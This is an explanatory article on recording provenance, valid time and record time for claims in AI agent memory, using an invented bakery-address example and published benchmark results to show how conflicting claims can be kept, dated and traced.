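# Provenance and timestamps in AI agent memory: keeping conflicting claims and tracing them to their sources

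## How agent memory works and what a claim loses without its source

Agent memory is a store outside a language model that an AI agent writes to and reads from across sessions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. The store may be a folder of text files, a database or a graph of entities and relations. It holds short notes, such as a customer's address, a decision about a project or a lesson from a failed attempt. These notes come from users, documents, tools and other agents, and they sometimes conflict. To resolve a conflict, an agent or a person checking its work needs each note's source and the period it concerns.

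### Why the store sits outside the model

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its output depends only on its parameters, which are numbers fixed during training, and on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory methods, gives these limits as the reason memory has become its own research direction. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT recalling that a user is vegetarian. Software around the model wrote this down and inserts it into each new conversation, without the model itself having learned anything.

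An agent's memory can be as simple as a directory of files, as in the setup that Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes. The model outputs a command to view, create or edit a file, and the developer's application runs the command on storage the developer controls. Anthropic also adds an instruction to the prompt, warning the model that its context window may be reset at any moment and that it risks losing any progress it has not saved to the directory.

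A longer context window relieves some of this pressure, and so does retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Han and colleagues distinguish both from memory, which in their usage also involves deciding what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. The distinction matters when information changes. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), points out that when a user states a preference and later reverses it, both statements remain in the transcript. A longer context window doesn't settle which of them should guide the agent.

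### Write, consolidate, retrieve, answer

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the memory cycle with three functions. Formation, *F*, turns what the agent has just seen or produced into candidate memories. Evolution, *E*, integrates those candidates into the existing store, merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what seems useless. Retrieval, *R*, takes the store *M*, the agent's current observation *o* and its task *Q*, and returns a selection *m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*). The agent then acts on *o*, *m* and *Q*. The store affects the agent's action only through *m*, so if *F*, *E* or *R* drops a name or date, that detail cannot influence what the agent does next.

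Agent memory systems rarely store a conversation whole; a language model reads it and extracts short statements. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) describes a design that, by its account, virtually all current systems share. The system extracts statements from documents, emails or meeting transcripts and searches the store for similar ones. A language model then labels each new statement as create, update, reinforce, conflict or skip, according to how it relates to the old ones. The label determines whether an older statement stays, changes or gains support. A further step combines the material into facts that change over time.

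Consolidation is the rewriting of conversations or older memories into shorter lasting ones, usually by a language model. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's earlier list of saved memories tended to go stale, and in April 2025 it introduced a background process, which it calls dreaming, that curates memories from the chat history. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* gives OpenAI's example, in which "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The new sentence is more useful, but it is a derived claim, meaning that the system produced it from other claims. The user stated only a plan, and unless a later conversation mentioned the trip, nobody said that it happened.

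Retrieval selects stored claims and places them in the context window, where the reader, a model, uses them to answer or act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that even a correct answer does not reveal which evidence supported it, and they distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting it.

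### Why similarity of meaning does not reveal what is current

Most agents find their memories by similarity of meaning, which the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls the dominant approach. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, and a small distance between two lists suggests that the texts are related (OpenAI, *Vector embeddings*). The system embeds the question the same way and returns the stored claims whose lists are closest to the question's.

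Similarity search works well for finding claims about the right subject, but the old and new versions of a claim are both about the right subject. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. The question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" matches both stored sentences about equally well, because it names Sagan and neither team. Murshed tested 468 facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, taken from Wikidata, the open database behind Wikipedia. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time and the current version first 46.4% of the time. Conventional keyword search did slightly worse, ranking an outdated version first 59.2% of the time, so the problem is not specific to embeddings.

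Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that contradictions were, on average, no further from the original claim than restatements were. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" differ by a single value, while a paraphrase may change half the words. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, contradictions averaged a similarity of 0.812 to the original and restatements 0.800. The sample was small (22 contradictions and 32 restatements) and Yadav is describing his own product, so the order of the two averages deserves little weight. But the two groups overlapped so much that no similarity threshold for recognizing restatements was right more than two-thirds of the time. *TEMPS* (2026) points to a cause in the language encoders from which such search tools get their representations. These encoders are not trained to make distinctions of time.

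Dates can often identify the current version of a claim when similarity can't. When Murshed reordered the two closest matches by date, the current version came first for 92.5% of the questions. Those dates gave the year in which each value held. A store may have kept only the day on which each note arrived, and sorting by that date can put an older value ahead of the current one.

### The bakery's address

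In an invented example, a wholesaler's agent stores delivery addresses and receives four pieces of information about the same bakery in March.

| Arrived | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The bakery's owner, in a message | "14 Oak Street" |
| 10 March | A driver | The bakery moved to 9 Pine Street on 1 March |
| 12 March | A web directory, last edited in 2025 | Oak Street |
| 15 March | The owner again | Goods go to Pine Street, invoices to Oak Street |

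Each row produces at least one **claim**, a stored statement treated as something a source asserted rather than as a fact. For example, "The owner wrote on 3 March that the bakery's address is 14 Oak Street" remains true even if the address is wrong or only partly right, or if the bakery later moves.

**Provenance** is the record of where a claim came from: its source, the passage that supports it and the steps that changed it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, defines provenance in *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. The provenance of the claim about Pine Street leads back to the driver's report of 10 March.

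Database researchers distinguished two kinds of time long before language-model agents existed. **Valid time** is the period in the world during which a claim is said to hold. **Record time** is the period during which the memory held the claim as its current view. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) calls record time "transaction time". Users usually supply valid time, while the system generates record time. Record time cannot extend into the future, and nobody can revise its past. For Pine Street, valid time begins on 1 March and record time on 10 March. The first date is part of the driver's claim and may be wrong, while the second comes from the system's clock.

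*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the last term, **conflict**. Each piece of evidence *x* has a key κ(*x*), which is its subject, and a value ν(*x*), which is its claim about that subject. Two pieces conflict when κ(*x*₁) = κ(*x*₂) and ν(*x*₁) ≠ ν(*x*₂). Whether claims conflict therefore depends on how narrowly the keys are defined. If the key is "the bakery's address", Oak Street and Pine Street conflict. If deliveries and invoices have separate keys, the owner's explanation of 15 March contains no conflict. Oak Street in February and Pine Street in March don't conflict either if the keys include the month. A conflict is thus a pair of claims about the same thing that cannot both hold for the same time and scope.

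### What a store of bare sentences could not answer

Suppose the agent had kept only the sentences. On the evening of 12 March, its memory would contain "The bakery's address is 14 Oak Street", "The bakery's address is 9 Pine Street" and, again, "The bakery's address is 14 Oak Street".

The stored sentences don't identify who said what. A driver who has stood outside the new premises is a good source for where to deliver the flour, but a poor one for where the owner wants the bills sent. Without names, the agent can't give more weight to the person better placed to know, and it doesn't know whom to ask.

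The store also cannot show when an address became valid. The date of the move might explain why a delivery went astray on 4 March, but the entry "9 Pine Street" does not include that date. Adding only the date each entry arrived would make matters worse, because the directory entry arrived last but has the oldest content. Sorting by date, which worked so well in Murshed's test, would put this outdated listing first. AAIF warns more generally that the newest information is not always the most authoritative.

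Two sentences support Oak Street and one supports Pine Street, but the two count as a majority only if their sources are independent. The directory may have copied its entry from the bakery's own website, which would mean counting the owner's word twice. An entry from 2025 is also no evidence about a move in March. A system with a "reinforce" label could easily apply it here and become more confident of the wrong delivery address. The system that *Beyond Downstream QA* examines at least keeps the observation that triggered each change to a fact, so someone could later find the mistake.

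Finally, a manager may want to know what the agent knew on 5 March, when it sent a van to Oak Street. Its memory then held one claim, from the owner herself, and the agent had no reason to doubt it. According to the driver, though, the bakery had left four days earlier. The answer to "Where was the bakery on 5 March?" is therefore Pine Street, while the answer to "Which address did the memory hold on 5 March?" is Oak Street. Only a store that records both when a claim was true and when it was stored can give both answers. If the memory holds only bare sentences, the manager can't tell whether the dispatch was reasonable or a mistake.

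### What can go wrong

One risk is overwriting a claim that was right. The sample edit in Anthropic's documentation replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green", which leaves no record of blue in the file. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, list writing, reading, updating and deleting as the four basic operations of memory. They define an update as a step from one state of the store to another, and don't require the earlier state to be kept. If the agent had made such an edit on 10 March, it would have lost Oak Street, the correct address for invoices. Merging carries a similar risk. An early version of Yadav's system merged near-duplicates as they came in, and it correctly answered 62% of questions about a set of unchanging project facts, against 82% for the version that kept them apart.

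Keeping every claim active is also risky, because stale claims, which were once correct but no longer hold, cause harm. Bronsdon reports that an agent described a vendor's approval as pending a week after he had cleared it. Zhou and colleagues measured the harm in simulated tasks where methods that had worked earlier stopped working. An agent that kept all its old notes active succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. They explain that if retrieval shows a stale value with probability ξ and the model follows it with probability η, the stale value adds at least ξη to the error rate. Once ξη exceeds the benefit of the claims that are still current, the agent would do better with no memory.

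A summary can also lose the source of a claim. By 12 March a consolidation step might well produce "The bakery is at 9 Pine Street; Oak Street is its old address." This reads smoothly, but no source states that Oak Street is the old address. AAIF describes the general danger that a mistaken conclusion can outlive the material it came from. Without a link back to the owner's message of 3 March, nobody could discover that the summarizer had inferred "old".

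Even when the memory keeps a claim's source and date, the model reading it may ignore them. Retrieving the right claim is not enough to get the right answer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a small open model's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when it received more retrieved text, although the newest statement was present every time. Most of its errors came on questions where the text also included an obsolete version of the statement.

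## What to record with each claim

Suppose the driver's message of 10 March read "Bakery's at 9 Pine Street now. The assistant says they moved on the 1st." An agent could store only "The bakery moved to 9 Pine Street on 1 March". The extraction prompt in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) requires this kind of rewriting, in which "Melanie: I like art" becomes "Melanie likes art". A sentence that names everyone it concerns still makes sense when a search finds it months later, but this one records Melanie's remark as a fact about her. A fuller record keeps the readable sentence and stores the circumstances of the original remark in separate fields.

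### A working record

| Field | Value for the driver's report | Who or what can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The bakery moved to 9 Pine Street on 1 March | Model |
| Speaker | The driver, relaying the shop assistant | Model |
| Channel | Drivers' messaging app, with the message's number | Software |
| Supporting passage | Characters 0 to 72 of the message | Model, with a check by software |
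| Writer | The extraction model and its version | Software |
| Operation | Extraction from a message | Software |
| Parent claims | None | Software and model |
| Valid time | From 1 March, end unknown | Model |
| Record time | From 10 March, end open | Software |
| Status | Active | Fixed rules |

Most of these fields have a counterpart in *Provenance and traceability*, the documentation for a memory product from the database company SurrealDB. The speaker and the writer need separate fields because their mistakes cast doubt on different claims. If the driver went to the wrong shop, his other reports from that day are worth checking, whereas if the model misread "the 1st" as 1 April, the other claims it extracted are.

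Searches use a claim's status to determine whether it is still current. *SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) uses the values active, superseded and invalid. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes unresolved, tentative, confirmed, superseded and retracted. Its design, which is specified but not yet built, leaves a withdrawn claim unedited. If the driver wrote "Sorry, wrong bakery", the store would add that message as a new record and derive the status "retracted" from it, so the withdrawal would have its own source and date.

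### What software knows and what a model has to infer

The program that receives a message should directly record the channel that delivered it, the model called to extract the claim and the time on the program's own clock when it saved the result. Passing these fields through a model could garble them. The program can also identify the account that sent the message, but not who is speaking in it, because a driver may have forwarded a customer's text or two drivers may share a phone. Only a person or a model reading the text can tell that "the assistant says" introduces another speaker, or that "the 1st" means 1 March.

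A model can pick the passage that supports a claim, and a program can check that the passage exists. In SodaMem, the model has to name the passage behind each claim, and software rejects the claim if that passage does not occur in the source message. This check is easy to run and catches invented quotations, but it misses genuine quotations attached to the wrong statement. For example, "9 Pine Street" occurs in the driver's message, so it would pass as support for "Invoices go to 9 Pine Street". Cheng and colleagues therefore want a second check that the claim asserts no more than the passage supports. They leave open whether a model or a set of rules should perform it, and expect errors either way.

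Wang and colleagues treat how a provenance record came about as a separate attribute, which they call provenance origin. For example, two records can both name the driver as the speaker, one because he had logged in and the other because a model guessed. With this attribute, a person checking a claim can see which names are less reliable.

A confidence score that the model assigns is weak evidence, because it comes from the same reading as the claim, and a misreading can distort both. The score also stays in memory, where another model may later take "confidence 0.95" to mean that somebody checked the claim. If the agent rereads its own note and raises the score, it does so without any new information about the bakery. SurrealDB instead sets trust by the type of source, ranking administrators' documents above casual conversation. This rule is crude, since an outdated customer list would outrank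 a report from a driver standing outside the shop, but a person can find the rule and change it.

Doubt that the speaker expressed is different. If the driver wrote "I think they've moved", the "I think" belongs in the statement.

### When one person reports what another said

The driver had seen the shop at 9 Pine Street, but he relied on the assistant for the date. If the record listed only "driver" as speaker, a reader would assume he knew himself when the bakery moved. The record above names both people. A careful extractor would also store the current address as a second claim, with only the driver as speaker.

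When A says that B said something, A may have misreported B, and B may have been mistaken. The store has A's words but usually not B's. It is therefore fairly certain that A made the report, less certain that B said it, and even less certain that what B said is true. The chain of speakers also shows when two reports are not independent, as when a second driver repeats the date after talking to the same assistant.

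PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes such chains. *PROV-DM* (2013), which sets out the data model, includes an example in which Luc copies a paragraph from Paul's blog. The PROV record attributes the copied paragraph to Luc and the blog to Paul, and connects the two with a link of the type "quotation". For the bakery, the record would name the driver as the author of the message and the assistant as the author of the remark, even though the store never received the remark itself.

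### The PROV model

PROV has three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities or with them. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does; it can be a person, an organization or a piece of software. In a simplified version of PROV's notation, the driver's report looks like this:

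```
used(extraction, message)
wasGeneratedBy(claim, extraction)
wasDerivedFrom(claim, message)
wasAttributedTo(message, driver)
wasAssociatedWith(extraction, model)
```

The message and the claim are entities, the extraction is an activity, and the driver and the model are agents. The third line is needed because an activity can use something that its result does not derive from. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used that paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an extraction program that also reads the previous four messages for context when it looks for the people and things a message mentions. Those messages are inputs, but a claim about the bakery's move need not derive from any of them.

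PROV can also mark something as a primary source, meaning that it comes from somebody with direct experience and knowledge of the topic at the time. This is a relation between two entities, so the same message can be a primary source for one claim and not for another. The driver's message is a primary source for the shop's current location, but not for the date of the move.

A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that is itself an entity, so a store can record who made the statements. If a model inferred that the assistant supplied the date, the store can put that inference in a bundle and attribute the bundle to the model.

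Times in PROV are optional and record when events such as the creation or use of an entity happened. Developers who use PROV for agent memory therefore need to add an attribute for valid time.

### Why-provenance and where-provenance

Database researchers have studied the narrower problem of finding the stored data behind a query result. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) describes a way to compute this data. It distinguishes why-provenance, the source data that had some influence on whether the result exists, from where-provenance, the location from which the query extracted the result.

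Suppose that on 16 March the agent prints "9 Pine Street" on a delivery note. The where-provenance of that text is the driver's message, because the owner's message of 15 March did not give a house number. The why-provenance also includes the owner's message, because the agent used the address on her instruction that goods go to Pine Street. A manager who saw only the passage with the house number would think the agent had relied on a driver's word, and would not know that the owner had decided where goods should go. The working record stores the where-provenance in the supporting passage and the why-provenance in the parent claims.

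*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) reviews a third kind, how-provenance, which describes how the sources combined. It can show whether a result needed two sources together or either would have been enough. The delivery note needed both messages, so if the driver withdrew his, the agent would no longer have a house number.

A database can compute all of this because a query specifies how its result depends on the data. Nobody has such a specification for a language model's answer. Software can log which claims the model received, but the log is too broad because it includes claims the model didn't use. The model can also list the claims it relied on, though that list may be wrong. Wang and colleagues call a connection a "candidate link" when content may have passed from one item to another but nobody has recorded that the first supports the second. Links to parent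 claims that come only from a log of inputs should have the same label.

### What was true, and what the memory held

Valid time and record time each have a start and an end. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, Niksarli and Baheti (2026) store them as closed-open intervals, written [*s*, *e*), which include the start and exclude the end. If one address ends on 1 March and the next begins that day, 1 March belongs only to the new address.

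An as-of query specifies a world date *v* and a knowledge date *r*. A claim with valid interval *V* and record interval *R* is in view if

*v* ∈ *V* and *r* ∈ *R*.

If the agent accepts the driver's report on 10 March, its store needs three rows for the delivery address. An unknown start date counts as earlier than any date in the query.

| Row | Delivery address | Valid time | Record time |
|---|---|---|---|
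| 1 | 14 Oak Street | [unknown, open) | [3 March, 10 March) |
| 2 | 14 Oak Street | [unknown, 1 March) | [10 March, open) |
| 3 | 9 Pine Street | [1 March, open) | [10 March, open) |

The manager wants to know about the van that went to Oak Street on 5 March. The query returns only row 1, Oak Street, when *v* and *r* are both 5 March, and only row 3, Pine Street, when *v* is 5 March and *r* is 12 March. The van therefore went to the wrong address, but that address matched the agent's records at the time. A van sent to Oak Street on 11 March would be harder to excuse, because the query returns Pine Street when both dates are 11 March.

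Row 2 is easy to leave out. Without it, a manager who asked on 12 March for the bakery's February address would get no result, because row 1 had left the current view by then and row 3 starts in March. Writing 1 March into row 1 as its end date would save a row, but a query for the address on 5 March, as known on 5 March, would then return nothing, even though the agent had an address when it sent the van.

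Wan and colleagues add mention time, which is when the conversation containing the claim took place. In a live chat, it is almost the same as the start of record time. If the wholesaler imports last year's messages today, the two are a year apart, and "last Friday" in a message can only be interpreted relative to the mention time.

### Graphiti's four timestamps

Rasmussen and colleagues built both time axes into a commercial memory service, Zep. Its open-source engine, Graphiti, stores a fact as a link between two entities, such as the bakery and an address, and gives each link four timestamps. "Created" and "expired" mark the start and end of record time, while "valid" and "invalid" mark the start and end of valid time. Each link also leads back to the messages or documents the system derived it from. However, Zep's *Context Graph overview* cautions that knowing a fact's source does not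 guarantee that the fact is correct.

The system's clock supplies the first pair of timestamps. A language model works out the second pair from the text, using defaults given in its prompt. If a fact is in the present tense, the model uses the date of the message as the start. If the text gives only a year, the model uses midnight on 1 January of that year, and if it gives no information about time, the model assigns no date. When the system finds that a new fact contradicts an old one for an overlapping period, it sets the old fact's "invalid" date to the new fact's "valid" date.

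Applied literally to the bakery, these rules produce the following timestamps.

| Timestamp | 14 Oak Street | 9 Pine Street |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 3 March | 10 March |
| Expired | 10 March | none |
| Valid | 3 March | 1 March |
| Invalid | 1 March | none |

The Oak Street address has an end date two days before its start date because the present-tense default used the date of the owner's message as the date the address began to apply. Graphiti also writes the "invalid" date into the existing link, so a query about what the memory held on 5 March has to ignore an end date that the system added only on 10 March. The "expired" timestamp makes that possible. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) separately criticizes Zep on whether its searches use the dates.

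### Separating a memory from its versions

Other designs also use two time axes; *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists MemStrata and TOKI among them. Niksarli and Baheti combine the two axes with a distinction between a memory's identity and its content. Each memory has one permanent node in a graph database that holds only an identifier. The text, the embedding and the four timestamps are stored in version nodes attached to it. When the agent updates a memory, the program closes the old version's record-time interval, removes its "current" label and attaches a new version. Deleting a memory closes both intervals but erases no data. Links between related memories connect the permanent nodes, so updates don't break them.

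W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes the same arrangement for a web page. The page is one entity, W, and its versions, W1 and W2, are separate entities that "specialize" it. If a reader quotes W1 accurately, later edits to the page don't make the quotation wrong.

The arrangement works well when a source revises its own statement. It works less well when the driver contradicts the owner, because his report is not a new version of hers, and a single chain of versions would suggest that she had changed her mind. The update procedure also does not change the old version's valid time, so to answer a question about February after the update, the program would have to write an additional version, equivalent to row 2 above.

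Niksarli and Baheti tested their store on 60 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long, synthetic chat histories. On questions that required reasoning about time, an ordinary search of current versions found the answer to 5 of 8, and a search restricted to a world date found the answer to 3 of 8. They attribute the loss to the order of operations. The program fetched the 100 most similar versions, including old ones, before discarding those with the wrong dates, and it ranked the rest by similarity alone. A difference of two questions is too small to show that dated search is worse, but it does show that good timestamps alone do not ensure a good search.

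### Missing dates, late reports and unreliable clocks

Missing dates caused trouble long before AI agents existed. Cheney and colleagues open their survey with an incident from September 2008, when Google News promoted an undated article about United Airlines' near-bankruptcy. The events were almost six years old, but investors thought they were recent, and the airline's share price collapsed.

If a source gives no date, it is safest to record explicitly that the date is unknown. SodaMem marks a date it cannot work out as unresolved. Cheng and colleagues leave an unknown end of an interval open instead of inserting a placeholder, and interpret it as "still true as far as known". When a source gives only a rough date for an event, they make the interval cover the whole period given, so an event "in 2025" would span the whole year rather than the first midnight of January. Programs must also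 handle missing dates. The filter that Niksarli and Baheti print accepts a version with no end date but does not handle a missing start date, so a claim with no start date would be left out of every search by world date.

Using the date of a conversation as the date a claim became true can hide a mistake. In their test, Niksarli and Baheti treated each statement as valid from the date of its session. In the bakery's case, Pine Street would then be valid only from 10 March. A query for 5 March would return Oak Street even with everything the agent later learned, and the delivery would look correct.

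Late reports can cause errors in a store that favors whatever arrived last. Graphiti consistently prioritizes new information when deciding which facts to invalidate. If a program imported the web directory's entry on 12 March and used that day as the reference date, the present-tense default would make Oak Street valid from 12 March, and the priority rule would end Pine Street's validity the same day, even though the directory was last edited in 2025. Cheng and colleagues use arrival time only to break ties, because it shows when the system learned a claim and has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

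People also get dates wrong. Wan and colleagues mention users who say "two months ago" about something three months old. SodaMem therefore ranks a claim higher when its date fits the question, but does not exclude a claim just because the event's date falls outside the period asked about.

Timestamps can also be misleading for ordinary reasons. A driver's phone may be set to the wrong day, and a message sent at half past midnight in Berlin carries the previous day's date in universal time. A store can keep the sender's timestamp as part of the evidence and take record time from its own database, as Niksarli and Baheti do. When several machines write to the store, their clocks may differ by more than the time between two updates, so the database should also number the updates. These measures don't protect against someone who can edit the database; that requires tamper-proof logs.

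### The price of more fields

The cost of recording these fields is hard to estimate from published figures. Wan and colleagues report that SodaMem answered 92.8% of 500 LongMemEval questions correctly, at an average of $0.00161 per question. The accuracy figure is from the best of three runs (the median was 90.6%), and the same model answered the questions and graded the answers. The price excludes extraction, the step in which the system finds the passages and dates for each of its 235,840 stored claims.

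Fields that software sets need no extra model call, and a message number with two character positions takes up a few bytes. Each field that a model infers uses more tokens and can introduce another error. If the budget is tight, the fields that the agent could not reconstruct later take priority. A model can find the speaker or the date of an event by rereading the original message, as long as that message survives unchanged. The channel, the writer and the record time may not appear in the text, so they could be lost if the program does not save them when the message arrives.

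## Recognizing that two claims conflict

When the driver reports the move to Pine Street, the agent must decide whether the report concerns the same attribute of the same thing as a stored claim. If it does, the agent must also decide what kind of difference there is between them before it replaces or merges anything. A database stores each value in a named column, which settles much of the first decision in advance, but an agent has to infer the attribute from a sentence such as "they're on Pine Street now".

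The agent can get each decision wrong in two ways. It can miss a match, which leaves Oak Street active beside Pine Street, or it can find a match where there is none, so that a new claim displaces one that is still true.

### Kinds of difference

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between a newer state that replaces an older one, a user's correction of a mistake, and states that hold in different contexts. It warns against applying a "newest claim wins" rule to all three. Attributes with several values and disagreements between sources also need separate treatment.

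| Kind | Example | The older claim |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | The bakery was on Oak Street and moved to Pine Street on 1 March | Was true until the change |
| Correction of an error | The driver writes "Sorry, I meant number 19, not 9" | Was never true |
| Disagreement between sources | For 12 March, the driver gives Pine Street and the directory Oak Street | May or may not be true |
| Difference of scope | Goods go to Pine Street, invoices to Oak Street | Is still true for invoices |
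| Several values at once | The bakery takes deliveries on Tuesdays, and also on Fridays | Is still true |

A change and a correction both replace an old value with a new one, but only a correction means the old value was never true. If a user lived on Oak Street in February and later moved, Oak Street is still the right answer for February, whereas a mistaken house number 9 is wrong for every date. Words like "sorry" and "I meant" help identify a correction, but "Actually, it's Pine Street" could be either.

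*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conflicts of scope from disagreements by what information is missing. In a conflict of scope, each claim *m*ᵢ holds only if the context *c* lies in a set *C*ᵢ, and the sets do not overlap. Once somebody supplies *c*, for example by asking where to send an invoice, the conflict disappears. In a disagreement, two or more sources give different values for the same attribute, and the missing information is how reliable each source is, so knowing the context doesn't help. The paper also describes behavior that keeps switching, which is easy to mistake for a simple change. If the owner wanted morning deliveries in January, afternoons in February and mornings again in March, the latest message is a poor predictor of what they will want in April.

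Attributes with several values are common. In a larger version of Murshed's benchmark, 2,436 of the 2,904 changing facts had more than one valid value at some point. On those facts, a store that kept one value per fact returned 87.1% of the currently valid values, even with perfect information about which statements belonged together. A store that kept everything and favored recent statements returned 93.7%. Yadav's system therefore replaces a value automatically only if the new claim has the same subject and relation as an old one and the relation takes a single, changeable value.

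Dates alone can't establish whether two claims conflict. A patient's new drug, for example, may replace an old one or be added to it. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* compares a fixed rule, under which newer information may replace anything except a one-time event, with a system in which a model judges the content and its links to other entries. The rule found 28.6% of the true replacements, with a false-archiving rate of 17.6%. The model-based system found 53.9%, with a false-archiving rate of 7.6%, but still missed almost half of the replacements.

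### Events that invalidate a claim without mentioning it

Suppose the driver had written only "There's a hair salon at 14 Oak Street now". He does not mention the bakery, yet the stored address is probably out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. In their notation, a new message *m*ₙ, together with world knowledge *K*, implies that an older belief *v*ₒ about attribute *a* is false:

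*m*ₙ ⊨_K ¬*v*ₒ(*a*)

A later message can imply that an old belief no longer holds, even if no message since the old one has explicitly negated or corrected it. Sometimes both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In other cases, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the agent should stop suggesting the bike.

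Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios, hid each pair of messages in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about each. The first was a direct question about whether the old claim still held. The second was based on the assumption that it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third was a request for help that depended on the new situation, such as a commute plan for the week. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, got 55.2% right overall.

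| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Asked directly | False premise in the question | Help that depends on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Knock-on from another attribute | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |

So the model could usually recognize the change when asked about it, but then accepted the premise of a question that assumed the opposite. That is a reason to check for conflicts when a claim arrives, before someone asks a misleading question.

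A memory system can retrieve an outdated entry and still fail to recognize that a new message conflicts with it. LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in the test, compares each new message with the three most similar stored entries. The outdated entry was among the three in 60.5% of cases, but the model marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update.

Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, sorts memories into a fixed scheme of life domains. When a message changes one part of the scheme, a model identifies other parts that the change might affect, then classifies each entry in them as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. For instance, a message about moving house triggers a review of entries about the commute. Adding CUPMem raised accuracy with the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain may not carry over to other material, since CUPMem came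 last of eight memory systems on all four benchmarks in the clinical comparison above, where GPT-5 answered the questions.

A system can also infer too much. A broken leg rules out cycling for some weeks but doesn't end the habit. One of the *STALE* scenarios treats a scorpion in the user's boot, driven indoors by dry heat, as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a case with worse consequences, in which a system had filed a permanent allergy in a slot for the user's current state of health, and a passing cold superseded it. When a conflict rests on inference alone, it is safer to mark the older claim as doubtful and ask. The hair salon is a good reason to call the bakery before the next delivery, but the bakery's new address is still unknown.

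### The same thing under different names

People rarely repeat a full name. The driver may write "Miller's" for what the customer list calls "Miller & Daughters Bakery". StaleBench measures how this affects search. From 5,839 facts, Murshed selected the 892 that changed at least once and never had two values in the same year, and 468 of these are the test facts. The facts cover nine relations, such as a player's team or a company's owner. A program turned each value into a sentence and added the sentences to the store in chronological order. It then queried the store for each fact's current value, always using the subject's full name. The score is the proportion of queries for which the top search result contained that value.

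In the hard version, only the first sentence about a fact has to contain the full name. Later sentences use a short form where one exists, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. If a method in the table classifies a new sentence as describing a fact already in the store, the new sentence overwrites the old one. The last two columns are for the hard version. A split fact is one whose sentences went into several slots, and a mixed slot contains sentences about more than one fact.

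| Method | Full names | Short names | Split facts | Mixed slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 0.972 | 0.169 | 89.3% | 3 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.859 | 0.513 | 55.3% | 98 |
| Fuzzy linking | 0.968 | 0.714 | 13.2% | 35 |
| Linking with a table of short names | 0.972 | 0.776 | 6.6% | 25 |
| Language model | 0.846 | 0.459 | 52.4% | 10 |
| Perfect matching | 0.979 | 0.827 | 0% | 0 |

Exact-name matching searches each sentence for names from a list of subjects. It is almost perfect when writers use those names. When they use only a surname, such as "Ebrard", it finds no match and stores the sentence as a new fact, so the old sentence stays in memory. Because the old sentence contains the full name, it resembles the question more closely than the new one. The top result was outdated for 80.8% of the questions.

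A similarity threshold treats a new sentence as stating the same fact as the nearest stored sentence if their embeddings are close enough. Much of the closeness between two versions of a fact comes from the shared name. Without the shared name, the method misses more matches and also makes more false ones, since a sentence about somebody else in a similar office may be nearer.

Fuzzy linking compares each run of capitalized words in the sentence with the names in the list of subjects, using their three-character sequences. The score is the number of sequences two names share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in either name. "Ebrard" has four sequences, all of them among the twelve in "Marcelo Ebrard", so the score is 4/12, or about 0.33. The program picks the subject with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold chosen on the other 424 facts.

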